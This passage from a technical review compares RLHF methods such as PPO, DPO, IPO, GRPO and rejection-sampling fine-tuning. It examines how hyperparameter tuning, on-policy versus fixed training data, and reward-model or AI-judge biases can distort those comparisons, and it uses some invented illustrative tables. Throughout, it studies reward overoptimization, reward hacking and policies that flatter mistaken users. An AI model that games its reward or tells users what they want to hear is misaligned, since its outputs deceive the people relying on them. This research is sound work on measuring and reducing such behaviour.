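Spangher and colleagues write that the best values for the weight of the KL penalty tended to be at the low end. In their table, 17 winners had the lowest weight, 16 the middle one and 15 the highest. Chance alone would give about 16 each, so this is what we would expect if the weight made little difference. The best weight for any one algorithm may therefore be mostly luck, and copying it from the table is unlikely to help much.

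The table also lists zero as the best regularization weight for DPO in two of the three conditions. This weight must be some coefficient other than β, because a β of zero makes the standard DPO loss the same for every policy. A reader who followed the table and set β to zero would get the SFT model back.

PPO had as many trials as most of the other algorithms, but perhaps for the wrong hyperparameters. The third hyperparameter in its grid was the sampling temperature. Xu and colleagues had found that normalized advantages and a larger batch made the difference on code, but the grid included neither. Xu and colleagues also used a policy learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while two of PPO's three winning configurations in the later study used 10⁻⁷. Neither value is wrong, since the models, tasks and batch sizes differed, but the PPO training runs in the two papers were quite different. Spangher and colleagues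 acknowledge that concentrating on a single algorithm might give better results than their broad survey.

### Ease of tuning as a merit

A practitioner might object that if PPO needs expert settings to beat DPO, a comparison of perfectly tuned methods hides that drawback. In the WebGPT experiments, PPO needed hyperparameter tuning and best-of-n did not, which gives best-of-n an advantage for a team with little time or compute.

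The objection holds for that kind of decision, and researchers can measure ease of tuning directly. They can calculate how good the best result would be after one trial, two trials and so on, with settings drawn at random from the grid. The next table gives these results for methods B and C from the invented example.

| Number of random trials | Expected best of method B | Expected best of method C |
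|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 61.1% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| 6 | 63.0% | 67.0% |

B is the better choice for a team that can run up to three trials, and C is better for a team that can run four or more. Reporting only the optimum would mislead the first team, and reporting only a default would mislead the second. If one method needs less compute to train, the budget in the same table can be given in GPU-hours instead of trials, which allows that method more trials.

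Gorbatovski and colleagues' means over the top three settings are a rough version of this measure. ORPO had the best single score of the four pairwise methods but the lowest top-three mean. A team that expects to get close to the optimum but not reach it might therefore prefer IPO. The researchers also found that methods with a reference policy in the loss were generally more stable across settings, although this did not affect the best score they could reach.

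Any measure of robustness depends on the grid, though. Adding unworkable learning rates makes every method look fragile, and a grid centered on values already used for DPO will make DPO look robust. A method's reputation can also mislead. DPO has fewer hyperparameters than PPO, but a poor choice of just two of them produced the 295-point Elo gap.

Ease of tuning also doesn't help explain what causes a model's behavior. If a PPO model flatters users because its team chose poor settings, another team with better settings may never see the problem. A thorough search for the highest reward can also make flattery worse. On the Great Wall prompt, a team that tries only β = 1 gets a policy that agrees 48% of the time. A team that also tries 0.51 and 0.25, and keeps the policy with the highest average reward, gets one that agrees 95% of the time. The two extra trials would account for the whole difference,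 even if one team used PPO and the other DPO.

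## On-policy and off-policy training data

Two carefully tuned methods can still differ in their training data. In the usual comparison of DPO with PPO, the DPO model trains on a fixed set of response pairs, often generated by another model, while the PPO model trains on responses it has just generated. If PPO performs better, the reason could be its loss (the formula that turns scores into updates) or the responses it trained on.

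On-policy data are responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from another model, from people, or from an earlier version of the same model. DPO can use either kind. In online DPO, the current policy generates several responses to a prompt, a reward model or an answer checker selects a better and a worse one, and the policy trains on that pair. Iterated DPO does the same in a few large rounds. RFT can run once, on samples from the starting model, or in rounds, each using samples from the latest policy.

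| | Fixed responses | Responses resampled during training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss compares two responses | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
| Loss weights single responses | One round of RFT | PPO, GRPO, iterated RFT |

The losses in the bottom row are similar. RFT weights each kept response by 1 and each discarded response by 0, while PPO weights responses by the advantage, which can be negative. Offline DPO is at the top left of the table and PPO is at the bottom right, so comparing them changes both the loss and the data source.

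### What fixed pairs leave undecided

Suppose a dataset for the Great Wall prompt compares the agreeable response only with correction A, and raters prefer the agreeable one 73% of the time. With β at 0.51, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy is about seven times as likely to give the agreeable response as correction A. The policy from earlier, with 70% for agreeing and 10% for each correction, meets this condition. So does a policy that agrees 7% of the time, gives correction A 1% of the time, and splits the other 92% between corrections B and C. Both policies minimize the loss, so these pairs alone don't determine how often the model will flatter the user.

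Sampling new responses removes the ambiguity. More than 99% of new pairs sampled from the second policy would include B or C. That policy's log-ratios imply that raters choose the agreeable response over B 28% of the time, but they actually choose it 73% of the time. Training on the new pairs would therefore push the policy back toward agreeing.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Any policy PPO can reach from a set of preference pairs also minimizes the DPO loss on those pairs, but the DPO loss has other minimizers that PPO can't reach. PPO's reward model also has to extrapolate to responses missing from the dataset. However, PPO's KL penalty applies to every response the policy generates, including those outside the dataset.

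Their 2024 experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model show how much this can matter. When the team applied DPO to a public set of safety comparisons, starting from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, 55.4% of the resulting model's answers were safe. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's safe responses, which moved the model closer to the data, raised this to 71.8%. The team then brought the data closer to the model by having that model write new pairs, which a learned reward model labeled. The safety rate reached 86.7% after one round of DPO and 99.7% after two, level with PPO, but iterated DPO stayed far behind PPO in helpfulness.

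On the dialogue task from the previous section, iterated DPO closed 63% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. Its failure on programming problems is weak evidence against on-policy data, because some of the training responses didn't come from the model. For many problems the model never wrote a correct program, so the team used the dataset's solution as the preferred response.

### One loss, two sources

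To isolate the data source, Tang and colleagues used a single loss throughout. They chose IPO, a relative of DPO that moves the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target. Their offline runs applied it to a fixed dataset of pairs. In their online runs, the current policy wrote both responses and a preference model picked the winner. That preference model had learned from the same dataset, so the online runs had no extra source of judgments. (As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger model stood in for people.)

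The main experiments used T5 models with 770 million parameters on four tasks: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The team measured KL by the Rao-Blackwellized method. At equal KL, online training generally had a higher win rate against a fixed baseline than offline training did. Its peak win rate was also higher on all four tasks, with the largest differences on summarization and helpfulness.

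Unequal tuning doesn't explain why offline training did worse, because it was tuned more than online training. The online runs all used one configuration. For the offline runs, the team varied the learning rate, β and the length of training, and pooled all the results on one chart. The resulting selection effect favored offline training. The imbalance was smaller for summarization, since the online settings came partly from earlier work that had tuned them extensively on that task.

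#### Five possible explanations

Online training might outperform offline training because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run along with its label. Training offline on these pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. When they shuffled the pairs before training, the results were little better than with the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came close to online training. The shuffled runs used the same responses and labels as the online run, so neither can account for most of the gap. Shuffling broke the match between each pair and the policy learning from it. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the match doesn't have to be exact.

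The fixed dataset might also have contained poor responses, so the team replaced it with pairs written by the final online policy, which had a high win rate. Offline training on these better responses barely improved on the SFT model. One reason could be that two good responses differ too little to provide much training signal, so the team also paired responses from an early online checkpoint with responses from the final one, but that didn't help either. Offline training did better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, where training starts.

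The team also considered how accurately the models rank responses. An IPO or DPO policy can rank any two responses by their log-ratios, but the separate preference models were more accurate. They ranked 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. Among the offline runs, however, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate. The online policies wrote better responses but ranked only about half of the dataset's pairs correctly, or slightly fewer. The preference model's accuracy may therefore help online training, but improving an offline policy's ranking accuracy is unlikely to improve its responses.

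The gap between online and offline training might also come from the pairwise loss. The team replaced IPO with imitation of the better response in each pair, which is close to RFT with best-of-2 samples. Online training still did better on two tasks, but the difference nearly disappeared on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, training on shuffled data from an online run worked about as well as the online run itself. How much stale data hurts therefore depends on the loss, so no single correction for data source would fit every comparison.

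Finally, the team tested whether larger models still need fresh data by training policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and offline training shrank slowly as the models grew. The shuffled online data caught up faster on two of the three tasks where the trend was measurable. These models are small and old by current standards, and the experiment can't show whether the gap would eventually close.

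Tang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tajwar and colleagues that found no clear gain from online training when the responses with the highest reward were already in the fixed dataset.

### Changing the loss and the source separately

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that generates the responses receives the latest weights. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO, either keeping the generating model's weights fixed or refreshing them every few training steps or after every step. They compared these runs with GRPO, refreshing the weights after every step. They scored math responses with an answer checker and responses to ordinary chat requests with a reward model.

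| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Switching from offline to online DPO raised the math score by 5.0 points, and switching from online DPO to GRPO lowered it by 0.6. A paper that compared only offline DPO with GRPO would report the net 4.4-point gain as the effect of reinforcement learning. Changing the data source also had a larger effect than changing the loss on the chat benchmarks. Moving from offline to online DPO raised scores by 29.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard, while moving from online DPO to GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.9 points and raised the Arena-Hard score by 3.9.

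The offline DPO data in this experiment came from the starting model. They were on-policy at the first update and became stale as the policy changed, so another model's style or mistakes did not cause the large gap. Moderately stale data worked well on math, where refreshing the data every 100 updates gave 58.9%, as good as online DPO, but the same interval was too unstable to use on chat requests.

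Lanchantin and colleagues did not match the runs on KL, and in some DPO runs they updated the reference policy during training, which loosens the limit on drift. The online chat models tended to write longer answers because the reward model scored longer answers higher. The team reduced this effect by adjusting for length when choosing checkpoints, but some of the chat gain may still come from exploiting the reward model. They left the fourth combination, GRPO on fixed responses, for future work.

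Shenfeld and colleagues ran all four combinations of a related design on science questions. They crossed the data source with whether the model also learns from wrong answers:

| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learns only from correct answers | SFT | Imitation of the model's own correct answers |
| Also learns from wrong answers | SimPO | GRPO |

The two methods trained on fresh responses behaved alike, as did the two trained on fixed responses. At the same accuracy on the new task, the methods trained on fresh responses had a smaller KL divergence from the starting model and had forgotten less. The test covered only one task. SimPO's wrong answers came from an external model, so its data differed from GRPO's in source as well as age.

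If fresh data let a model reach the same accuracy with less drift, then a model trained on fresh data will tend to score higher at equal KL, whatever its loss function. PPO could therefore score higher than offline DPO at every KL because of the data source alone.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning against GRPO

RFT and GRPO can start from the same prompts and use the same answer checker, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the data from the effect of the algorithm. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared them on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. In the synthetic task, the model had to filter and transform a range of integers in several steps, then report one number, such as the sum or the median.

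One set of training prompts had 100 easy problems, and a second had 100 problems of mixed difficulty. The third, curated set contained the 73 problems from the second set that the base model had solved in at least one but not all of eight attempts.

For RFT, Chaudhry drew 192 responses per prompt from the base model in a single round and trained on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO drew eight responses to each of eight prompts from the current policy at each of its 300 steps, for a total of 19,200 responses. RFT had the same total on the easy and mixed sets, but 14,016 on the curated set.

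RFT received 27 tuning runs, nine for each prompt set. GRPO received none and used a single recipe, mostly copied from an earlier paper on the same task. The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems, averaged over three training seeds. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
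| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

RFT was tuned more than GRPO but did worse, as the more heavily tuned method did in Tang and colleagues' experiments. RFT also trained on nearly four times as many tokens as GRPO on the easy prompts. GRPO's answers were longer and more often cut off at the length limit, which counted as an error, but GRPO stayed at least 6 points ahead even when Chaudhry counted every cut-off RFT answer as correct and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong.

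Chaudhry registered the curated comparison in advance but added iterated RFT on the curated prompts after seeing the test results. Iterated RFT used three rounds of 64 responses per prompt. The first round sampled from the base model, and each later round sampled from the policy trained in the previous round. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, which is 3.2 points above single-round RFT and recovers about 30% of the 10.9-point gap.

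That 30% is a rough estimate of what fresh data contribute. It could be too high, because iterated RFT also took more training steps and trained on more correct answers. Running the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points, so the 3.2-point gain is not much larger than the noise. The estimate could also be too low, because iterated RFT refreshed its samples three times and GRPO refreshed them 300 times. The other 7.7 points reflect this difference in refresh frequency, along with GRPO's use of wrong answers, its comparison of responses within a group, its higher learning rate and its larger number of responses.

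GRPO's loss also changes which prompts the model learns from. If all eight responses to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, their advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Among the mixed prompts, the share that contributed nothing rose from under 30% at the start of training to more than 60% at the end, so GRPO increasingly trained on problems that the model could solve only sometimes. RFT kept every correct answer, and most were to problems that were already easy for the base model. Hard problems made up 34% of the mixed prompts but only 7% of the answers RFT kept.

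Giving RFT the curated prompts did not fix this. RFT's accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with the mixed set, contrary to Chaudhry's prediction. Even within the curated set, easier problems still supplied more correct answers than harder ones. A cap on the number of answers kept per prompt might work better, but Chaudhry did not test one.

Sampling from the current policy also isn't enough by itself. In a single control run, GRPO received a random reward, and accuracy fell to 47.7%. The data were as on-policy as in the ordinary runs, but the reward carried no information about which answers were right.

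The experiment covers one synthetic task and one model. A program checks whether answers are correct and assigns the reward, so the experiment can't show how the two methods respond to errors in a learned reward model. Chaudhry set GRPO's KL penalty to zero and did not compare the methods at equal KL, so GRPO may have gained more simply because it moved further from the base model. Single-round RFT had almost the same accuracy as the base model, so it is a weak representative of filtered fine-tuning.

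*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found RFT competitive with GRPO and PPO. Its version of RFT sampled from the current policy at every iteration and drew prompts from about 860,000 problems, whereas Chaudhry's version used at most 100 prompts. The two results are compatible if RFT needs fresh samples or many prompts to be competitive.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also changes the data source while keeping the imitation loss. One version samples new responses throughout training. The other collects 50 steps' worth of responses in advance, trains on them, and repeats this seven times. Both keep only correct answers within a length limit. The paper concludes that on-policy data matter more than elaborate objectives or rewards. It calls the 50-step version off-policy. Lanchantin and colleagues, however, call DPO with a 100-update interval semi-online,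 and they found that it did as well as online DPO on math. The refresh interval is therefore more informative than either label.

### When another model's responses help

The off-policy data discussed so far have mostly been no better than what the policy could generate itself. A stronger model can supply better responses, and their quality may outweigh their mismatch with the policy. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with DPO on either their own responses or those of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B.

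The larger model's responses worked better for a Mistral model that had received little fine-tuning. Gemma 2 9B, which was already a capable chat model, reached a win rate of 68.4% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on its own responses and 65.8% when trained on Qwen's. The choice of outside model mattered more, since responses from Athene, another 70-billion-parameter model, gave only 57.2%. Anyone who compared PPO with DPO trained on Athene's responses could blame DPO's loss function for an 11-point drop in win rate caused by the data.

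Wang and colleagues also let the stronger model write the first few tokens of each response and had the policy finish it. With Gemma as the policy, this raised the win rate to 71.9%. The average reward rose almost to that of Qwen's responses, while the responses remained nearly as typical of Gemma as those Gemma wrote alone. However, they tuned the learning rate and the number of starting tokens for this method, while the on-policy baseline used settings from an earlier paper. Some of the 3.5-point gain may come from this tuning.

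The best source of preference data can change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) ran two rounds of DPO with every combination of on-policy and off-policy pairs. Llama 3 did better with its own responses throughout, while Phi-2, a small model, did better with off-policy ones. Zephyr did better with on-policy data only after a round on off-policy data. The paper's explanation is that a model first needs to learn preferences that its own responses don't yet express, and then needs to refine them.

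This fits a limit on fresh data described in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026): online preference optimization mainly reshapes what the model already produces. A policy can't receive a reward for a response it never writes. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO made correct answers more frequent but didn't make more problems solvable. The base model solved 98% of a sample of test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

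The harm from a mismatch between the model and its training data can still outweigh the benefit of higher-quality responses. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on its own responses, then repeated the whole pipeline with responses from aya-3B. The gains shrank to at most 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. The paper argues that response quality doesn't explain the drop, even though aya-3B is smaller and might write worse responses, because the same thing happened when the models' roles were reversed. Off-policy DPO still beat off-policy SFT, so the loss function also made a difference.

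Fixed data can still be useful. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalize as well as reinforcement learning, given a suitable data source and enough data. An offline method may do poorly only because the dataset was a poor match for the model.

### A confound or part of the method?

PPO's designers meant it to learn from its own samples, so few people would call a version trained without such samples PPO. Tang and colleagues chose IPO partly because it isn't clear how to train with PPO's loss on a fixed dataset. The bottom-left cell of the first table has no PPO run, so a comparison of the two losses has to use fresh responses for both.

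A team choosing what to deploy doesn't need to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the sampling. The compute that PPO uses to generate text is part of the choice. But online DPO belongs in the same comparison, since a team with enough compute to generate responses for PPO usually has enough to generate them for DPO. Refreshing the response-generating model every few updates may be a good compromise, because it lets the team generate many responses in parallel.

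The answer is different for someone who wants to know why a PPO model flatters its users. Treating on-policy sampling as part of PPO would obscure the fact that it can also cause flattery in DPO models. Online DPO with PPO's reward model is the natural control, but switching from offline to online DPO changes both the responses, which are now sampled from the current model, and the labels, which now come from a reward model instead of directly from people. Relabeling the fixed offline pairs with that reward model separates the effects of these two changes. The following numbers are invented.

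| Run | Responses | Source of labels | Loss | Agrees with a mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed | People | DPO | 40% |
| Relabeled offline DPO | Fixed | Reward model | DPO | 55% |
| Online DPO | Fresh | Reward model | DPO | 65% |
| PPO | Fresh | Reward model | PPO | 70% |

Here the gap between offline DPO and PPO is 30 points. The reward model's labels account for 15, the fresh responses for 10 and the loss for 5. A paper that reported only the first and last rows might attribute all 30 points to PPO. Making the changes in a different order could give a different split, because the effect of fresh data can depend on the loss, as it did in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

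## Reward models and AI judges as the standard of quality

Most of the comparisons described so far used a model instead of people to judge the results. Either a language model picked the better of two answers, or a reward model scored each one. Even when two methods have equal KL, equally good settings and the same training data, their ranking can be wrong if the judge's mistakes favor one of them.

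### Why researchers use a gold reward model

Human labels cost too much for this kind of work. A win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons, so a curve through 20 policies takes 50,000. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a reward model, because the effects they wanted to measure were small and fitting their curves took many measurements. People also label too slowly to track a training run as it happens. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization relied on synthetic judgments.

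Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. They called this the gold model and used it to label the 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred.

The gold model supplies the training labels and also scores the results, so within the experiment its scores are correct by definition. Even the largest proxy had only half as many parameters as the gold model. This difference in size imitates the gap between human judgment and a model trained to predict it.

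Later work has mostly kept this design. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses the same gold model and justifies substituting it for human labelers on the grounds that it is much larger than the proxies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also uses a 7-billion-parameter gold model to test best-of-n with up to 405 responses.

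A judge that is larger than the proxy can still be wrong about what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup captures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and human intent. As an example of the second gap, they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

A reader who applies a gold-model result to people has to assume that the gold model is right, that its errors are unrelated to the proxy's, and that they affect every method equally. Using the synthetic labels also requires assuming that people never disagree.

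### Labels without disagreement

Gao and colleagues tried sampling labels with probabilities based on the gold scores, but this gave noisier results, so they kept deterministic labels. Human annotators agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. On the Great Wall prompt, people prefer the agreeable response to a correction 73% of the time, whereas deterministic labels from a gold model with the same scores would favor it every time.

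Noise-free labels could make DPO look worse against IPO than human labels would. With human labels, DPO's loss on the Great Wall pairs is lowest when the policy agrees 70% of the time. If every label favors the agreeable response, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so the policy moves toward agreeing every time, whatever the value of β. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap, so the policy would stop there.

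*AlpacaFarm* (2023) simulates human feedback and compares the results directly with those from real human feedback. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell as methods optimized the learned reward more strongly. With plain GPT-4 labels, it never fell, so a team relying on them would have thought it could safely optimize for much longer. The fall reappeared when the simulator imitated the variability of human annotators, and random label noise alone seemed to be enough to cause it. The paper suggests that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is then easier to exploit.

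Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of their gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among people. Averaging the scores of several reward models prevented overoptimization in best-of-n when the labels were clean, but not when they were noisy. So assuming that people never disagree can change which remedy seems to work.

### How often AI judges agree with people

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge picked the same response as the human voter in 68% of 155,577 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena.

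A judge's rate of agreement with voters can understate its accuracy, because the votes are noisy too. Suppose the voters and the judge each pick the better response 80% of the time, independently of one another. Two voters would then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and so would a voter and the judge. A judge that always picked the better response would still match only 80% of the votes.

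Errors on individual pairs can also cancel out. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) pools the verdicts of three models and compares them with human judgments of two Llama models' answers to 100 prompts. The pooled verdict matched the human judgment on 74% of the prompts. The larger Llama model won 66% of comparisons by the pooled verdict and 63% by human judgment, so most of the disagreements offset each other.

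These figures come from ordinary responses, though, and optimization produces unusual ones. Tang and colleagues found that their proxy preference model agreed less and less with the gold model as the policy drifted from the proxy's training data. A gold model is also trained on ordinary responses, so its accuracy could fall in the same way. The experiment can't detect such a drop because it uses the gold model's judgments as the correct answers.

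### Errors that the judge and the proxy share

Selecting responses by proxy score favors responses that the proxy overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction, where the winner is often a bidder who overestimated the item's value. A separate judge can reveal that a response was overrated only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

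Suppose that true quality and the proxy's errors are both normally distributed across responses, each with a variance of 1. For responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy, on average 1 point then reflects better true quality and the other point is error.

A gold model whose errors are unrelated to the proxy's would measure the correct 1-point gain on average, however noisy it was. Suppose instead that half of the variance in the proxy's errors comes from a mistake the gold model also makes, such as overrating confident answers, and the gold model makes no other mistakes. It would then measure a gain of 1.5 points. This gold model scores individual responses more accurately than a judge with independent errors of variance 4, but it is worse at measuring the gain from optimization.

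Shared errors would also delay the apparent start of overoptimization. The gold score can keep rising while true quality falls, as long as the policy is exploiting a mistake that the gold and proxy models share. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Their gold model and proxies were all GPT-3 models, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. When those labels were wrong by human standards and a proxy learned the mistake, both models shared it.

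### Random errors

The simplest kind of judge error is random and unrelated to which method wrote the better response. Spangher and colleagues compared each trained policy with the SFT model on 200 prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge. They report an accuracy of 70% for it but don't say what they measured this against. If w is a policy's true win rate, the apparent win rate is

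0.7 × w + 0.3 × (1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.4w

| True win rate | Apparent win rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 100% | 70% |

Errors of this kind pull every win rate toward 50%. On average they don't change the order of the methods, but they make real differences harder to detect. With 200 prompts, the apparent 54% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is hard to tell from a tie. Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is about right if the true win rate is 60% and the judge is perfect. If the judge is right 70% of the time, the chance falls to about 20%, and restoring it to 80% would take about 1,200 prompts.

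However, their results don't fit the assumption that errors are random. Random errors at this rate would limit even a perfect policy to a 70% win rate, but GRPO won 75% of the summarization comparisons. That is only 1.5 standard errors above the limit, so it could be luck. But DPO, IPO and a version of REINFORCE each reached 69%, which would require a true win rate of 97.5%.

The judge was probably more than 70% accurate on these pairs. If the 70% measures agreement with single human labels that are themselves right 80% of the time, the judge's real accuracy is 83%. An apparent win rate of 69% then corresponds to a true win rate of 78.5%, which is more believable than the rate implied by 70% accuracy.

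Spangher and colleagues also report win rates from a smaller judge with 2 billion parameters. The table shows a selection of their summarization results.

| Method | 2B judge | 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 66% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 75% |
| DPO | 62% | 69% |
| PPO | 54% | 58% |
| SLiC | 48% | 48% |
| DQN | 32% | 35% |

Across 18 methods and two tasks, 35 of the 36 win rates against the SFT model were higher with the larger judge, and one was unchanged. A difference in how often the judges made random errors would not explain this, because the more accurate judge would then raise win rates that were above 50% and lower those below it. The win rate of DQN, an older reinforcement learning method that did worse than the SFT model, also rose. So the larger judge systematically picked trained policies over the SFT model more often than the smaller judge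 did.

The change was also uneven, ranging from 0 to 10 points on summarization. GRPO was one point behind the leaders with the small judge and six points ahead of every other method with the large one. Some of this is probably noise, but whether GRPO appears to beat IPO depends on the judge.

### Errors that favor one method

Suppose two methods are both exactly as good as the baseline, but one writes longer answers. If the judge in effect adds 0.4 points to the longer answer's score, that method will win 60% of its comparisons with the baseline. Increasing the number of prompts from 200 to 20,000 reduces the standard error from 3.5 percentage points to 0.35, but the win rate is still 60%.

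#### Length and other surface features

Length is the best-studied bias of this type. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a paper about writing style in language research, summarizes the evidence that raters prefer longer responses, that preference optimization makes responses longer, and that length accounts for much of the measured gain. Raters and reward models also favor lists, bold text, links, emojis and answers that match the user's views.

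A bias toward long answers can look reasonable on ordinary data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which longer answers really are better, so a reward model learns to favor length. Optimization then produces answers that are longer than any in the dataset but no better for the extra length. They had seen this in other experiments with the same kind of task. A gold model that learned the same rule would also give those answers high scores.

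Correcting for length solves only part of the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with a version of DPO that discourages long answers. The model still overoptimized, possibly more than with standard DPO. It had better length-adjusted win rates than the standard DPO model, but did worse at low KL divergence from the reference model.

The preference for agreement is a bigger problem for research on sycophancy. A policy that always agrees with the Great Wall user would beat the reference policy 67% of the time if the judge had the same preferences as the raters, counting two agreeable responses as a tie. With a judge that always picked the correct answer, the policy's win rate would be 12.5%. If PPO agrees more than DPO does, a judge trained on human preferences may rate PPO's responses as better for that reason. Researchers therefore need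 to measure sycophancy separately, with questions that have known answers.

#### Judges related to the models they grade

A judge may also favor models that learned from a similar judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories. Its gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as labels. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

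The gold judge then labeled more pairs of human-written stories, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 judges on the labels. Some gave only a verdict, as the gold judge does, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges better predicted the gold judge's verdicts on human-written stories. But in online DPO, policies trained on the verdict-only judges' preferences reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge in seven of eight settings.

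Verdict-only judges may provide a better training signal. Or the gold judge, itself verdict-only, may give high ratings to whatever such judges reward. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, one with SFT and the other with GRPO, so format may not be the cause.

Raychev and colleagues had a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compare the highest-rated outputs on 80 prompts from two of the settings. It preferred the policies trained with verdict-only judges 42 times out of 80, which the team calls inconclusive. The gold ratings had put those policies ahead by 135 and 269 Elo points in the two settings, which on the usual scale corresponds to about 60 wins out of 80. Choosing each policy at its peak rating may have inflated the gaps somewhat, but much of the lead seems to depend on which model was judging. The second judge was another verdict-only Qwen3 model,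 so a less closely related one might disagree even more.

In one of the high-scoring settings, 94% of the stories from the policy with the verdict-only judge had the same opening line. A judge that compares one pair of stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, but a person who read ten of the stories would notice it.

#### Methods trained on the judge's own labels

In Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training, an 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled the training pairs and later judged the responses to determine win rates. It had also provided the preferences used to train the baseline policy that all the others were compared against.

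Online and offline training both learned from the gold model's labels, so neither had exclusive access to its preferences. But a method that optimizes those preferences more strongly will also learn more of the gold model's peculiarities, and the gold model will give it higher scores for them. If online training is the stronger optimizer, human judges might see a smaller gap between the two methods than the gold model's scores show.

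A comparison is less fair if only one method trained on the judge's labels. GPT-4-class models labeled UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset of preference pairs. If a team trains DPO on UltraFeedback, trains PPO with a reward model learned from human labels, and has GPT-4 judge the results, DPO has an advantage unrelated to its loss.

The problem can remain even when researchers try to avoid a synthetic setup. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* describes one of its tests as non-synthetic, but that test trains the reward model on UltraFeedback and uses GPT-4o in place of human judges. Closely related models therefore supply both the training labels and the final verdicts.

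### Win rates in place of gold rewards

DPO has no proxy score to compare with a gold score, so Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used win rates to measure overoptimization in DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained policies on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, and GPT-4 judged each policy's summaries against those in the dataset. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

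Their curves of win rate against KL look like the 2022 curves for PPO and best-of-n, but a win rate is on a different scale from a reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rate depends on the opponent as well as on the policy:

| Reward gain over the SFT model | Win rate against a baseline 1 point above SFT | Win rate against a baseline 4 points above SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
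| 2 | 73% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 95% | 50% |

The same steady improvement appears to level off when measured against the weak baseline and to speed up when measured against the strong one. A reward curve also starts at zero by definition, while a win-rate curve starts above zero because the SFT model already wins some of its comparisons.

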